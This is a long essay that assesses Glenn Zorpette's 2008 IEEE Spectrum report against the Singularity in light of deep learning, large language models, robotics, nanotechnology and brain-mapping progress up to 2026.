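# Glenn Zorpette's 2008 case against the Singularity, judged after deep learning and large language models

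## What the 2008 report said, and who said it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines smarter than people start designing still smarter ones, after which change becomes too fast for anyone to foresee. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its modern form. His *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) opened with the forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He also said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, a prediction he restated in *The Technological Singularity* (2010).

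The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a much larger public with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The nanotechnology researcher Richard Jones quoted Kurzweil's main forecasts in a 2008 blog post, *Coming soon (or not)*. Kurzweil predicted that machine intelligence would match human intelligence "within a quarter century", that nanobots (robots small enough to work inside cells or among neurons) would greatly lengthen life, and that the singularity would arrive in 2045. He also expected mind uploading, which means moving a person's memories and consciousness into a computer. People who expect the singularity, usually within decades, are called singularitarians.

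In June 2008 IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the engineers' association IEEE, published a special report on the Singularity. Glenn Zorpette, who wrote the introduction, held a degree in electrical engineering, according to IEEE.tv's *Glenn Zorpette*. Two months after the report came out, KurzweilAI's *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008* (2008) listed him, as the magazine's executive editor, in the line-up for that October's conference, alongside Kurzweil and Vinge, two proponents of the idea he had criticized.

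### Zorpette's argument

Zorpette's *Waiting for the Rapture* (2008) discusses death before turning to computers. Zorpette writes that people in every culture have longed to escape dying, and that readers should remember this when singularitarians promise that a person will soon be able to upload a mind and move it from one mechanical body to the next. That promise explains the nickname "the rapture of the geeks", which refers to the belief of some American Protestants that God will carry the faithful up to heaven. Because readers learn about the wish to escape death first, they are ready to see the technology as an excuse for it.

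The report then describes how the singularity would happen. Engineers would build a computer with greater-than-human intelligence, that machine would design a better one, and new generations would follow within weeks or days of each other. Cheap machine intelligence would then cause far greater economic growth than the Industrial Revolution did, and nobody can know what would happen after that.

Zorpette then criticizes science journalists for writing "respectful and essentially credulous" articles about the singularity. He argues that they could do so without the embarrassment of a UFO story because the believers had impressive careers, though usually in fields unrelated to neuroscience or biology.

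Zorpette's main target is Kurzweil, the leading spokesman for what Zorpette calls the "life-everlasting version" of the singularity. Zorpette asks why a mere journalist should doubt Kurzweil's conclusion that some people now alive will live indefinitely, and answers, "Because we all know it's wrong." He objects to wild extrapolation, specious reasoning, a weak grasp of neuroscience, physiology and philosophy, and above all a timetable just short enough to save the forecasters themselves. He gives no worked example of any of these and leaves the detail to the contributors. The objection to the timetable concerns the forecasters' motives, so it gives readers reason to suspect the date but doesn't show that it is wrong.

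Zorpette then turns to consciousness, the subjective experience that makes chemical activity in the mouth and nose into the taste of watermelon. He writes that Vinge's movement had split into many competing scenarios, but that the idea of a conscious machine is "central to them all". This fits badly with the account a few paragraphs earlier, which made the trigger a machine of greater-than-human intelligence and did not mention consciousness. Vinge's 1993 forecast was also about intelligence. The difference matters because Zorpette's main reason for expecting a long wait is that what anyone knows about how the brain creates consciousness "adds up to almost nothing". That reason applies to uploading and conscious machines, but much less to a singularity that needs only machines able to solve problems.

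### What Zorpette did not deny

Despite this tone, Zorpette concedes a lot. Zorpette says the brain is simply a computer, though a "very powerful and very odd" one, and that its reactions, including sensations, follow entirely from its stimulation and its own biophysics and biochemistry. Zorpette reports without dissent that most mathematical philosophers therefore conclude a machine could re-create all the brain's functions, including consciousness: "It's a matter of time." Zorpette also expected computers to become "really and truly ridiculously powerful" and electronics to begin to fuse with biology, and acknowledges that a lot of smart people accepted the singularity in one form or another and that some versions "dispense with the life-everlasting stuff". The magazine went further in its press release, which Nanowerk carried as *The singularity* (2008), summing up the introduction with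 a promise that a machine would one day become conscious and that this would be humankind's crowning achievement.

So the disagreement is about dates. Zorpette observes that a computer that becomes conscious 400 years from now is no use to a person afraid of dying, who wants it within 25 years at most, and says that timetable "grossly overestimates the speed of technical progress". The 25 years apply to machine consciousness, which people want soon because they hope to upload their minds. Zorpette sets no date for machines that merely outperform people at intellectual work. The essay closes by joking that anyone who meets Zorpette's uploaded mind in a virtual paradise in 50 years may say "I told you so."

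### The contributors

Zorpette says the magazine invited articles from about half a dozen people, most of whom had not publicly taken a side. The contributors did not agree with everything in the introduction, and they agreed on little among themselves.

Three of them were doubters. The science journalist John Horgan (2008), in *The Consciousness Conundrum*, contrasted the hopes of computer specialists with the views of neuroscientists. He reported that neuroscientists had no idea how a brain makes a conscious mind, and that many of them found talk of merging with machines naive. Jones (2008), in *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, wrote that nanotechnologists were doing useful and perhaps transformative work, but that none of it was likely to bring the bodily perfection singularitarians hoped for: "Not in the next century, anyway." The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*,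 accused singularitarians of extending growth curves far beyond what the curves describe, and of drawing public attention away from the problems technology was already causing.

The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi expected machines to become conscious. In *Can Machines Be Conscious?* (2008) they argued that consciousness depends only on mathematics, logic and the laws of nature, so nothing in principle prevents a machine from having it. They thought this would happen "eventually", but were not optimistic that modelling the brain would show anyone how to build such a machine in the next few decades. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, also expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008) he predicted machines with recognisably human cognition and consciousness,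 though probably not before 2030. He thought they would arrive gradually, and that people would stay a step ahead by putting the same technology into their own bodies. Brooks had already argued at the 2007 Singularity Summit that the singularity would be a period, not an event, according to IEET's *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*.

Robin Hanson and Vinge expected upheaval. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued from growth rates. By Hanson's figures, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, the farming population about every 900 years, and the industrial economy about every 15 years. Another jump of the same size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. Hanson thought the likeliest cause was machines that could replace human labour, since labour is the one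 thing the whole economy is short of. Hanson saw the best chance of getting such machines within a century in whole-brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain built from a very detailed scan.

The uploading Hanson described is hardly a paradise. He wrote that copying would make immortality possible in principle, but that few of the copies could afford it. He also thought that a machine was unlikely to improve itself explosively any time soon, and that the economic upheaval did not depend on one doing so.

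Vinge had the last word in the report and stood by the 1993 forecast of a singularity by 2030, barring catastrophe. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* lists the five routes Vinge considered. Only one was superhuman AI in a computer. The others were people made smarter by their computers, brains improved by biomedical means, humanity and its networks acting together as a superhuman being, and the world's embedded processors doing the same. Vinge thought the change might take only hours once it began.

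The magazine ran shorter pieces alongside these essays, including an article by Sally Adee on a project to map the human brain, a chart of believers and sceptics by Paul Wallich, and a survey of well-known technologists. The survey answers varied widely. IEEE Spectrum reported that Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's Law is named, was a sceptic but did not quite know why. Jeff Hawkins, an entrepreneur with an interest in neuroscience, ruled out runaway growth in intelligence but thought machines more intelligent than people might come quickly. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in a box printed with Koch and Tononi's essay, doubted that the singularity would happen "in the next couple of centuries", but added that if it did, humans "may well go the way of the dinosaurs".

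### The claims and their dates

Several contributors made predictions with exact or approximate dates. Where an author gave a number of years, the table counts from 2008.

| Year due | Author | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Horgan | If trends continue, supercomputers will exceed 10 quadrillion operations per second (a point granted to the singularitarians) |
| 2020 | Nordmann | Past gains in speed are no reason to expect brain–computer links as fast as speech by this date |
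| 2030 | Vinge | The singularity will have happened, barring catastrophe |
| 2030 | Brooks | Machines with human-like cognition and consciousness will probably not arrive before this date |
| 2033 | Zorpette | 25 years is far too short a time for a conscious machine, and so for uploading |
| About 2040 | Koch and Tononi | Modelling the brain will probably not have shown how to build a conscious machine ("the next few decades") |
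| 2058 | Zorpette | An uploaded Zorpette might be living in a virtual paradise (the closing joke) |
| About 2075 | Hanson | The next great jump in economic growth, on one of two reckonings; on the other it was already overdue |
| 2108 | Hanson | Copying the brain is the best chance of advanced machine intelligence by this date |
| 2108 | Jones | Nanotechnology will probably not have brought the singularitarians' transformation of human life |

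### Reactions in 2008

On 21 June 2008 a blogger at Provocative Future complained in *IEEE Spectrum issue on the Singularity* (2008) that many of the contributors had directed their scorn at immortality, uploading and runaway AI, all three of which the blogger dismissed as "emotional distractions". The blogger thought the real issue was that computing, biology and scarce resources would together change society so much that nobody could usefully predict anything past about 2050.

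Others felt that the magazine had treated Ray Kurzweil's views as those of a whole movement. A reader commenting on Jones's blog post suggested improving many of the articles by replacing "the singularity" with "Ray Kurzweil's personal ideas". Jones answered that critics could hardly do anything except address the published views of the most prominent spokesman. That answer defends Zorpette's passage on Kurzweil, which is explicitly about the life-everlasting version, but not his later statement about what is central to every version.

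"Reading the entire issue saddens me," Hanson wrote on the blog Overcoming Bias, complaining that opponents seldom tried to pin down where they disagreed and that only Vinge replied directly to the others. Hanson also noticed that the printed version of Hanson's article opened more boldly than the last draft sent to the editors. In the draft, Hanson wrote that the coming economy "may" follow a break as dramatic as the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but in the printed version Hanson expected a break more dramatic than either.

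The magazine's contents page also overstated an author's claims, announcing that Jones's tiny robots "violate the laws of physics". The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, pointed out in *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* that Jones had never said so, and had written the opposite in an earlier book. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly objected to Wallich's chart, which marked him as a "true believer" who expected the singularity within 30 years. Bostrom noted in an online comment that the same chart correctly quoted him as giving superintelligence less than a 50% chance by 2033.

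## Whether machine intelligence had to wait for brain science

Zorpette expected a long wait for machine intelligence because so little was known about the brain, whose complexity, Zorpette wrote, "dwarfs anything we've managed to fully understand, let alone build". This reasoning holds only if engineers must understand the brain, or at least copy it, before they can build something that does the same work. Zorpette implied this premise but never argued for it. Few people in the special report challenged it, because most of the believers in the Singularity took it for granted too.

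### A premise on both sides

Horgan's version of the premise rested on the neural code, the rules by which the brain turns electrical pulses, or spikes, into perceptions, memories and intentions. His *The Singularity and the Neural Code* (2016), an updated version of the 2008 article, reviews the candidates for this code. In the 1930s Edgar Adrian found that a sensory neuron fires faster as the stimulus gets stronger, up to about 200 spikes a second, which suggests that the firing rate encodes the information. In a temporal code the timing would matter as well, so the sequences 010101 and 100011, which contain the same number of spikes, could mean different things. Other researchers looked for the code in large groups of neurons firing in step, or in single cells that respond to pictures of one particular person. Horgan thought every candidate had serious flaws, and Koch told him there might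 be no universal code.

Horgan mainly used this argument against uploading and brain implants, which require reading the brain. It counts against machine intelligence only if programmers have to get their software from the brain, and Kurzweil largely expected them to. As Horgan described the plan, scientists would reverse-engineer the brain's software within a couple of decades, and programmers would use its tricks to make computers smarter. According to Brooks, Kurzweil also allowed for ordinary progress in AI. But Horgan and Kurzweil agreed on the main route and disagreed about how long it would take.

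Hanson favoured whole-brain emulation, in which researchers would "put aside the attempt to understand the mind" and copy a brain. A scanner would record the place and type of every part of every neuron. Researchers would model how each type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and a computer would run all the models together. If the scan and the models were accurate enough, the whole would behave like the original brain, even though nobody could explain why. Hanson expected scanners and computers to be good enough in a few decades, but thought the models might well take longer. He was encouraged that researchers already had adequate models of some parts after modest effort, and that a Stockholm University team had simulated 8 million neurons in 2004. The first such machine might cost billions of dollars, but the millionth copy perhaps only thousands.

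Hanson also considered a route to machine intelligence that didn't involve brains. The Cyc project had spent 23 years entering common-sense facts into a database, mostly by hand, in the hope that the program would one day know enough to read everything people have written. He called such scenarios interesting but unlikely to happen soon. Within about 15 years, language models were trained on much of the world's writing, without anyone having to enter common-sense facts by hand first.

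### Layers, weights and errors

A passage near the end of Koch and Tononi's essay came closer than anything else in the special report to what followed. It described vision systems built by Tomaso Poggio at MIT, which used many layers of "neuronlike elements" and learned to sort photographs into categories. These systems rivalled the best machine vision of the day but were "very brittle", and they performed worse when tested under the brighter skies of Southern California instead of in cloudy New England. Koch and Tononi suggested them as a possible start towards a conscious machine. They also expected software that could label thousands of common objects "very soon", and they were right. In 2012 a deep network from the University of Toronto, trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, won the main image-recognition contest, ImageNet, by a wide margin.

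The method, deep learning, trains many-layered artificial neural networks on examples instead of hand-written rules. The network calculates its answer layer by layer. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total on, usually after a simple adjustment such as replacing a negative total with zero. For a photograph, the first numbers are the brightness of the pixels and the last might be the probability that the picture shows a cat. The weights start out random, so the network's answers are useless at first.

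Training changes the weights. Suppose a single unit receives the input 2 and has a weight of 0.3, so its output is 0.6, when the right answer is 1. The squared error, a common measure, is 0.4² = 0.16. The gradient is the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes, which here is 2 × (0.6 − 1) × 2 = −1.6. Because the gradient is negative, a slightly higher weight would reduce the error. The training program therefore raises the weight by a small fraction of 1.6, say a tenth, from 0.3 to 0.46. The output is now 0.92 and the squared error is 0.0064. A large network has billions of weights, and an algorithm called backpropagation finds the gradient for each by working backwards, layer by layer, from the final error.

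A large language model (LLM) learns in the same way from text. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that does come next, so a probability of 0.2 gives an error of about 1.6 and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7. The text already contains the right answers, so developers can train on trillions of words without paying anyone to label them. They then train the model further on sample conversations, on people's ratings of its answers and on problems whose solutions a program can check. This second stage turns the text predictor into a system that answers questions and carries out tasks.

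Deep learning drew loosely on neuroscience. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts based the first artificial neurons on a simplified picture of real ones in 1943, and the layered networks used for images go back to studies of the visual cortex in cats. But backpropagation did not come from observing brains, and many neuroscientists doubt that brains do anything like it. Researchers did not have to decipher the neural code, scan a brain or explain how one works to develop deep learning.

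Some technologists still held that machine intelligence depended on brain science after deep learning's first successes. In June 2017 IEEE Spectrum published another special report, this time on copying the brain, and Zorpette again wrote the introduction. As summarized in the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Can We Copy the Brain?* (2017), the report looked forward to machines with "something like human cognition" and to neuromorphic computing, hardware and software that imitate neurons more closely. Jeff Hawkins, one of the technologists in the 2008 survey, wrote in his contribution, *What Intelligent Machines Need to Learn from the Neocortex* (2017), that deep networks were "still a world away from being intelligent" and that "we must understand the principles underlying human intelligence" and build on them. The experts surveyed by the magazine disagreed on dates. Crowder (2017), writing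 for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, noted that one expected computers to match the brain by 2029 and another in "maybe many hundred years".

That same month, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all later LLMs. Its inventors had been working on translation, and the design improved how the network used each word in a passage to interpret the others. Brain-like chips, by contrast, had found few users. IEEE Spectrum's *Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity* quoted a specialist who knew of "no compelling demonstration of a high-volume application" in which they beat the alternative.

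### Cats and dogs

Horgan reported in his article that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, acknowledged that the most powerful computers could not tell cats from dogs unless somebody "explicitly and painstakingly programmed" them to.

In 2007, Microsoft researchers introduced Asirra, a security test based on that weakness. It showed website visitors 12 photographs from an animal-adoption service and asked them to pick out the cats. People passed 99.6% of the time. The designers expected a computer to have no better than a 1 in 54,000 chance of passing, barring a major advance in machine vision.

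In 2008, the year of Horgan's article, Philippe Golle of the Palo Alto Research Center published *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA*. Golle's classifier sorted single pictures of cats and dogs correctly 82.7% of the time, which gave it a 10.3% chance of getting 12 in a row right. Minsky's statement was already half out of date, because the classifier learned the difference between cats and dogs from labelled examples, without anyone writing rules for it. But Golle still had to choose painstakingly, by hand, which features of colour and texture it should measure.

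Deep learning removed that step as well. From September 2013 to early 2014, the competition site Kaggle ran a contest on the Asirra pictures, with 25,000 labelled photographs for training. Pierre Sermanet won with a deep network that got 98.9% right. At that rate, a program would pass the 12-picture test about 88% of the time. The contest ended less than six years after Horgan's article, and neuroscience had contributed very little in between.

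### Ten quadrillion operations a second

Horgan relayed the second claim from the singularitarians, who assumed that the brain has a quadrillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, and that each handles 10 spikes a second on average. Counting each spike at a synapse as one operation gives 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) operations a second. Many singularitarians thought that computers would soon pass this rate and leave people in their "cognitive dust". Horgan accepted their forecast about speed. Japan's K computer passed the mark in 2011, but nothing remarkable followed, because speed was no use without software worth running.

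It is better to compare the total computing that goes into learning. Thirty years is about 950 million seconds, so at 10¹⁶ operations a second a brain would perform about 10²⁵ operations in its first 30 years. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released in 2025. Those estimates are about 2 and 50 times the brain's 30-year total.

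Broadly capable machines appeared at about the point where training matched the singularitarians' number, but that may well be luck. An operation on a chip is a single multiplication or addition, which is very different from a spike arriving at a synapse. A baby also starts with wiring that evolution has shaped, while a network starts with random weights and is then trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

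Steven Rose, a neurobiologist at the Open University, had a more basic objection, which Horgan reported in 2008. Rose suspected that synapses are the wrong unit for measuring the brain's capacity, because the brain also computes at larger and smaller scales, through genes and hormones among other things. Its total capacity could then be many orders of magnitude above the singularitarians' figure. The question is still open, but if Rose is right, LLMs acquired their abilities with a tiny fraction of the computing a brain does, which makes it even harder to argue that engineers had to match the brain first.

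### Brooks's four requirements

In 2008 Brooks offered a way to measure progress that did not mention neurons. He wrote that any true AGI would need a 2-year-old's ability to recognise objects, a 4-year-old's language, a 6-year-old's dexterity and an 8-year-old's social understanding. He thought getting a machine to do all four might take 10 years or 100. A decade later, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now* (2018), he explained what each ability involved. He wanted each machine judged by informed people who had spent a long time with both it and children of the right age, rather than by tests based on the list.

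Brooks wanted machines to do more with objects than label them. A 2-year-old can see that an oddly shaped thing is a chair, or that a rock would do as one, and can recognise a live giraffe after seeing one drawing of a giraffe. "Try that, Deep Learning," he wrote. By 2026 leading models that accept images can do most of this. They can explain why a rock would make a poor seat, and can often pick out an unfamiliar object after seeing one picture of it. They needed vastly more pictures than a toddler does, but Brooks did not specify how a machine should acquire the ability, so his requirement is largely met.

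In writing, LLMs far exceed Brooks's standard for language, the ability of a 4-year-old. They easily follow long conversations, cope with unfinished sentences and hypotheticals, and handle nonsense. His list also included following speech among several people in a noisy room, where children use tone and the direction of a glance to work out who is talking to whom. There is much less evidence that machines can do that.

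Dexterity is the clear failure. Brooks's 6-year-old ties shoelaces, eats with chopsticks, folds clothes and can safely pick up a cat. On 3 December 2026, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reported that robots were at last working out how to fold a single towel, one of their trickiest tasks yet. Google DeepMind has been putting its Gemini model into humanoid robots, which *Google DeepMind wants to build an AI brain* (Rogers, September 2026) presented as a test of whether Gemini's intelligence could work in the real world. Zorpette had named pattern recognition and fine control of muscles as the two things evolution had made the brain fantastically good at. Machines quickly caught up in pattern recognition but are still far behind in fine physical control. Gordon Moore, whose scepticism in the 2008 survey was otherwise vague, came close to predicting this. He pointed to the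 human ability to manipulate fingers, and did not see how machines would close that gap even if they became intellectually more capable than people.

The lag in robotics fits Brooks's timetable, since in 2008 he expected humanoids with dexterous hands by the middle of the century. He is impatient with claims that they are nearly here, and titled a recent essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. But he is not hostile to such robots. Anthony Jules, who founded a robotics company with him, said the current craze for humanoids was "kind of his fault", according to the Deccan Herald.

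Social understanding is the hardest requirement to judge. Brooks gave the standard example, the false-belief task, in which a child watches someone see a toy elephant in box A and leave the room, after which the experimenter moves the toy to box B. An 8-year-old knows that the person will come back and look in box A. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), Michal Kosinski of Stanford found that GPT-4 solved 75% of written tasks of this kind, about as many as 6-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman of Harvard had shown in 2023 that an earlier model, GPT-3.5, failed after trivial changes to the story. When the story said that a bag of popcorn was transparent but had a label reading "chocolate", the model still predicted that a person looking at the bag would believe it held chocolate. Current models are much stronger than either of these. It seems fair to say that machines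 meet the requirement in written stories, but Brooks also meant watching people act and helping them without being asked, and whether machines can do that is still unsettled.

After 18 years, two of the four requirements have been largely met, one partly met and one missed. The successes needed no brain science, and it isn't obvious that a lack of it explains the failure. The failure may come from a shortage of data, since the internet has plenty of text to learn from but cannot teach a robot how a towel feels in the hand.

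### Performance and competence

Brooks objected to this way of scoring machines when Zorpette interviewed him for *Just Calm Down About GPT-4 Already* (2023) in May 2023, two months after GPT-4 came out. Brooks confirmed that he did not expect LLMs to make AGI possible within a decade or so, and explained that people mistake performance for competence. If a person says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in the park, a listener can safely assume that the speaker also knows whether a Frisbee is edible and roughly how far anyone can throw one. A program that produces the same caption may have none of this knowledge. People are good at judging each other from small samples, but the same habit misleads them about machines.

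Brooks also said in the same interview that LLMs would not become AGI because they had no "underlying model of the world", only "correlation between language". Tangermann's *AI Expert Says ChatGPT Is Way Stupider Than People Realize* also quoted him on asking for help with obscure programming problems. He said the answers came with complete confidence but were wrong half the time. "It's looking it up," Brooks said. He said LLMs were good at "saying what an answer should sound like", which is different from what it should be.

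The diagnosis has not held up. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that, among a large number of points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026 and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The model could not have looked up the answer, because nobody had it, and sounding right would not have been enough, because a single false step would have invalidated the proof. Whatever is going on inside the model, "correlation between language" is a poor description of what it can do.

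A single proof is still a performance, and Brooks could reply that it is little evidence of ability outside mathematics. ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant to that objection. It is a set of small interactive games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to test how well a system copes with something new. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize's results as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

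The 100% came from a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Brooks's distinction applies here: if a person solved every game in one room and 70% of them in another, we would suspect a problem with the second room, but a model's drop shows that its ability depends partly on the setup. Even so, scoring 70.3% on unfamiliar games takes much more than looking things up, and eight months earlier the figure had been close to zero.

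Brooks was right that nobody should infer a machine's general competence from one impressive result. In the same year that a machine disproved Erdős's conjecture, a machine folding a towel was still news, and no human mathematician has such uneven abilities. But he was wrong to treat this caution as evidence that machines lacked the competence. Each ability has to be tested separately, and the results in language and mathematics have contradicted him.

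Brooks publicly scores his own forecasts. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he added new predictions about humanoid robots, LLMs and other technologies. In mid-2026 he retired the long tables he had kept since 2018, and wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that many things had gone in different directions than everyone had expected.

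## Mind uploading, nanobots and living indefinitely

Mind uploading and living indefinitely were the main targets of Zorpette's essay in IEEE Spectrum. Engineers used deep learning to build capable machines without understanding the brain, but both of these hopes depend on the biology that deep learning bypassed, because an upload has to reproduce one person's brain and living indefinitely means repairing one person's body. Many singularitarians expected nanobots to do both jobs, first keeping the body going and then traveling through the brain to read its contents into a computer. Zorpette's only comment on nanotechnology was a gibe at people who "chirp about mind uploading and nanomachine organ repair", and it was Jones who made the case against it.

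### Drexler's gears

The plan for nanobots came largely from K. Eric Drexler, a former student of Marvin Minsky at MIT. In the 1992 book *Nanosystems*, as Jones described it, Drexler imagined tiny rigid cogs and gears made of the strongest and stiffest materials, such as diamond, and powered by nanoscale electric motors. The gears would help attach molecules to one another and also do the machine's computing, much as levers and gears did in early calculators.

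Such machines could in principle make almost anything, including more machines. Jones gave the example of a new pancreas, which has at least 80 billion cells of about 10¹⁴ atoms each, or 8 × 10²⁴ atoms. A single machine placing a million atoms a second would need about 250 billion years to build it. If the machine consisted of a billion atoms and could copy itself, each copy would take 1,000 seconds. After 50 doublings, or about 14 hours, roughly 10¹⁵ machines could build the pancreas together in two hours. Some theorists worried that self-copying machines would run out of control and consume everything in reach, so Drexler and his colleagues later proposed nanofactories with fixed production lines instead.

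Living cells seemed to prove that something like this could work. A ribosome reads instructions from RNA and assembles a protein one amino acid at a time. According to Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*, Drexler argued that biology does this with soft materials and the accidents of evolution, so engineers with better materials should do much better.

Jones replied that this ignored the conditions inside a cell. At that scale water behaves like thick molasses. Its molecules constantly bombard every component, making it flex and stretch at random, and surfaces that come close together tend to stick. Proteins are the stickiest of all and might clog a nanobot's gears. In a cell, the jostling carries molecules around and the stickiness helps them assemble themselves, but a rigid gear would have to resist both.

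Jones concluded that rigid nanomachines might work only in a narrow range of environments. In a passage that the Foresight Institute reprinted, he wrote that if they needed cold and a vacuum, "their impact and economic importance would be virtually nil". He expected medical nanobots to take longer to develop and to be "more bio than bot".

### Challenges or showstoppers

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who worked on designs like Drexler's, sent the magazine a reply that it did not print. In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008), they called Jones's objections "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". Jones answered them point by point the following year in *Natural complexity, engineering simplicity* on his blog, Soft Machines.

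On stickiness, Freitas and Merkle said that engineers could already coat particles to keep proteins off. Jones agreed that a coating of brush-like polymer chains works pretty well in the laboratory, but said that the body still clears coated particles fairly quickly. On jostling, Freitas and Merkle said that diamond motors, unlike biological ones, don't need it to run. Jones answered that jostling would probably harm such motors, and that nothing inside a body can escape it.

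They also disagreed about whether very small pieces of diamond keep their structure. Freitas and Merkle said that most do if other atoms cap the surface properly. Jones cited simulations in which the surfaces of ideally capped particles, 1.2 and 1.4 nanometres across, rearranged even at low temperatures. Whether a piece keeps its structure depends on its size and shape, so a designer could not assume that any particular part would be stable.

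The hardest problem was the housing. Freitas and Merkle planned to seal the gears inside a case, and pointed out that manufacturers make most things in cleaner conditions than people use them in. Jones partly agreed. A microchip made in an ultra-clean factory works in a scruffy office, but only because it is completely sealed and exchanges nothing but electrical signals with the outside. A medical nanobot has to take in and release molecules, so its case needs openings that let the right molecules through and keep everything else out. Jones had seen no convincing design for such openings.

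Freitas and Merkle added that diamond machinery had received "zero years" of intense research, so the lack of results proved little. Jones noted that both men had held research jobs in the field, and that over 1,300 papers had cited Don Eigler's 1990 paper on moving single atoms. But he admitted that none of his objections proved the machines impossible, and Freitas and Merkle were right about that too. The lack of a disproof did not help Kurzweil's forecast, because a technology with this many unsolved problems is unlikely to arrive on schedule.

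### What arrived instead

Placing atoms one at a time is still laboratory work. The most impressive result so far may be the 11-qubit quantum processor that a Sydney team described in December 2025. The team used a scanning tunnelling microscope to position phosphorus atoms in silicon. The method needs an ultra-high vacuum, and the finished chip runs close to absolute zero. No laboratory is known to have built one of Drexler's diamond gears.

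DNA nanorobots look more like what singularitarians imagined. Researchers fold strands of DNA into a container or a tool that changes shape under particular conditions. In 2024 a group at Sweden's Karolinska Institute tested one that hides its cell-killing molecules until it reaches the acidic surroundings of a tumour. The test was only in mice, where it reduced tumour growth by up to 70%.

Nanotechnology has reached huge numbers of people in the form of lipid nanoparticles, the droplets of fat that carried the RNA in the Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna COVID vaccines. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia used such particles to treat a baby with a life-threatening metabolic disease. The particles delivered instructions for an enzyme that corrected a single wrong letter of DNA in the baby's liver cells. Jones had listed "fixing damaged cells or DNA" among the jobs that singularitarians wanted nanobots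 to do, and this treatment fixes DNA without gears. Stickiness even helps the treatment. Such particles reach the liver largely because a protein in the blood sticks to them and liver cells take up that protein.

Drexler's belief that deliberate design could improve on evolution has held up better than his designs for gears. AI programs now design proteins unlike any in nature. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins by computer, and South Korea had already approved a COVID vaccine based on a protein designed at his institute. But these proteins are soft molecules that work in water by folding and sticking, as Jones said successful nanomachines would. Jones's forecast covers a century and is holding up well so far.

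Nanobots in the brain are even further off. Kurzweil predicted that by 2030 they would create completely convincing virtual reality, and cited experiments in which electronics supposedly exchanged signals with neurons without touching them. Jones looked up the papers and described them on Soft Machines. In one experiment, the neurons had to grow directly on a transistor, in a flat layer. In the other, researchers had attached tiny semiconductor crystals to neurons and only suggested that later devices might control the cells. 2030 is about three years away, and nobody has built anything like the nanobots Kurzweil described.

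### From a worm to a fly

Without nanobots, researchers map a whole brain's wiring by killing the animal, slicing its brain and photographing the slices with an electron microscope. From the images they trace the connectome, a map of all its neurons and their connections. Koch and Tononi drew a "sobering lesson" from the first connectome, that of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Scientists had mapped its 302 neurons by 1986, but more than two decades later nobody had a working model of how its nervous system functions.

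Sally Adee's contribution to the special report was more hopeful. She visited Janelia Farm, a research campus in Virginia where scientists were studying the fruit fly. Boing Boing's *Reverse engineering the brain, IEEE Spectrum article* (2008) quotes her interview with the researcher David Adler, who saw no reason why engineers could not one day duplicate a human brain in silicon. "The fact that it's made out of meat is a red herring," Adler said. He imagined a layered map of the brain like Google's, with satellite views, street names and live traffic. The traffic layer would come from a scanner that showed individual neurons at work. His colleague Gerald Rubin expected to live to see such a scanner.

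The satellite view has come a long way since then.

| Published | What the map covers | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Roundworm | 302 | About 6,000 |
| 2020 | Half of a female fly's brain | 25,000 | 21 million |
| 2024 | A female fly's whole brain | 139,255 | Over 50 million |
| 2025 | A cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex | About 84,000 | About 523 million |
| 2026 | A male fly's brain and nerve cord | Over 166,000 | 125 million |
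| None yet | A human brain | 86 billion | Perhaps 200 trillion |

Janelia completed its map of the male fly's central nervous system in September 2026, when Berg, Beckett and colleagues published it, with help from Rubin's laboratory, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026). Google built AI systems for the work that turn flat images into three-dimensional neurons, as Januszewski and Jain described in *A connectomics milestone* (2026). People still had to check the results. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to an estimate in MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

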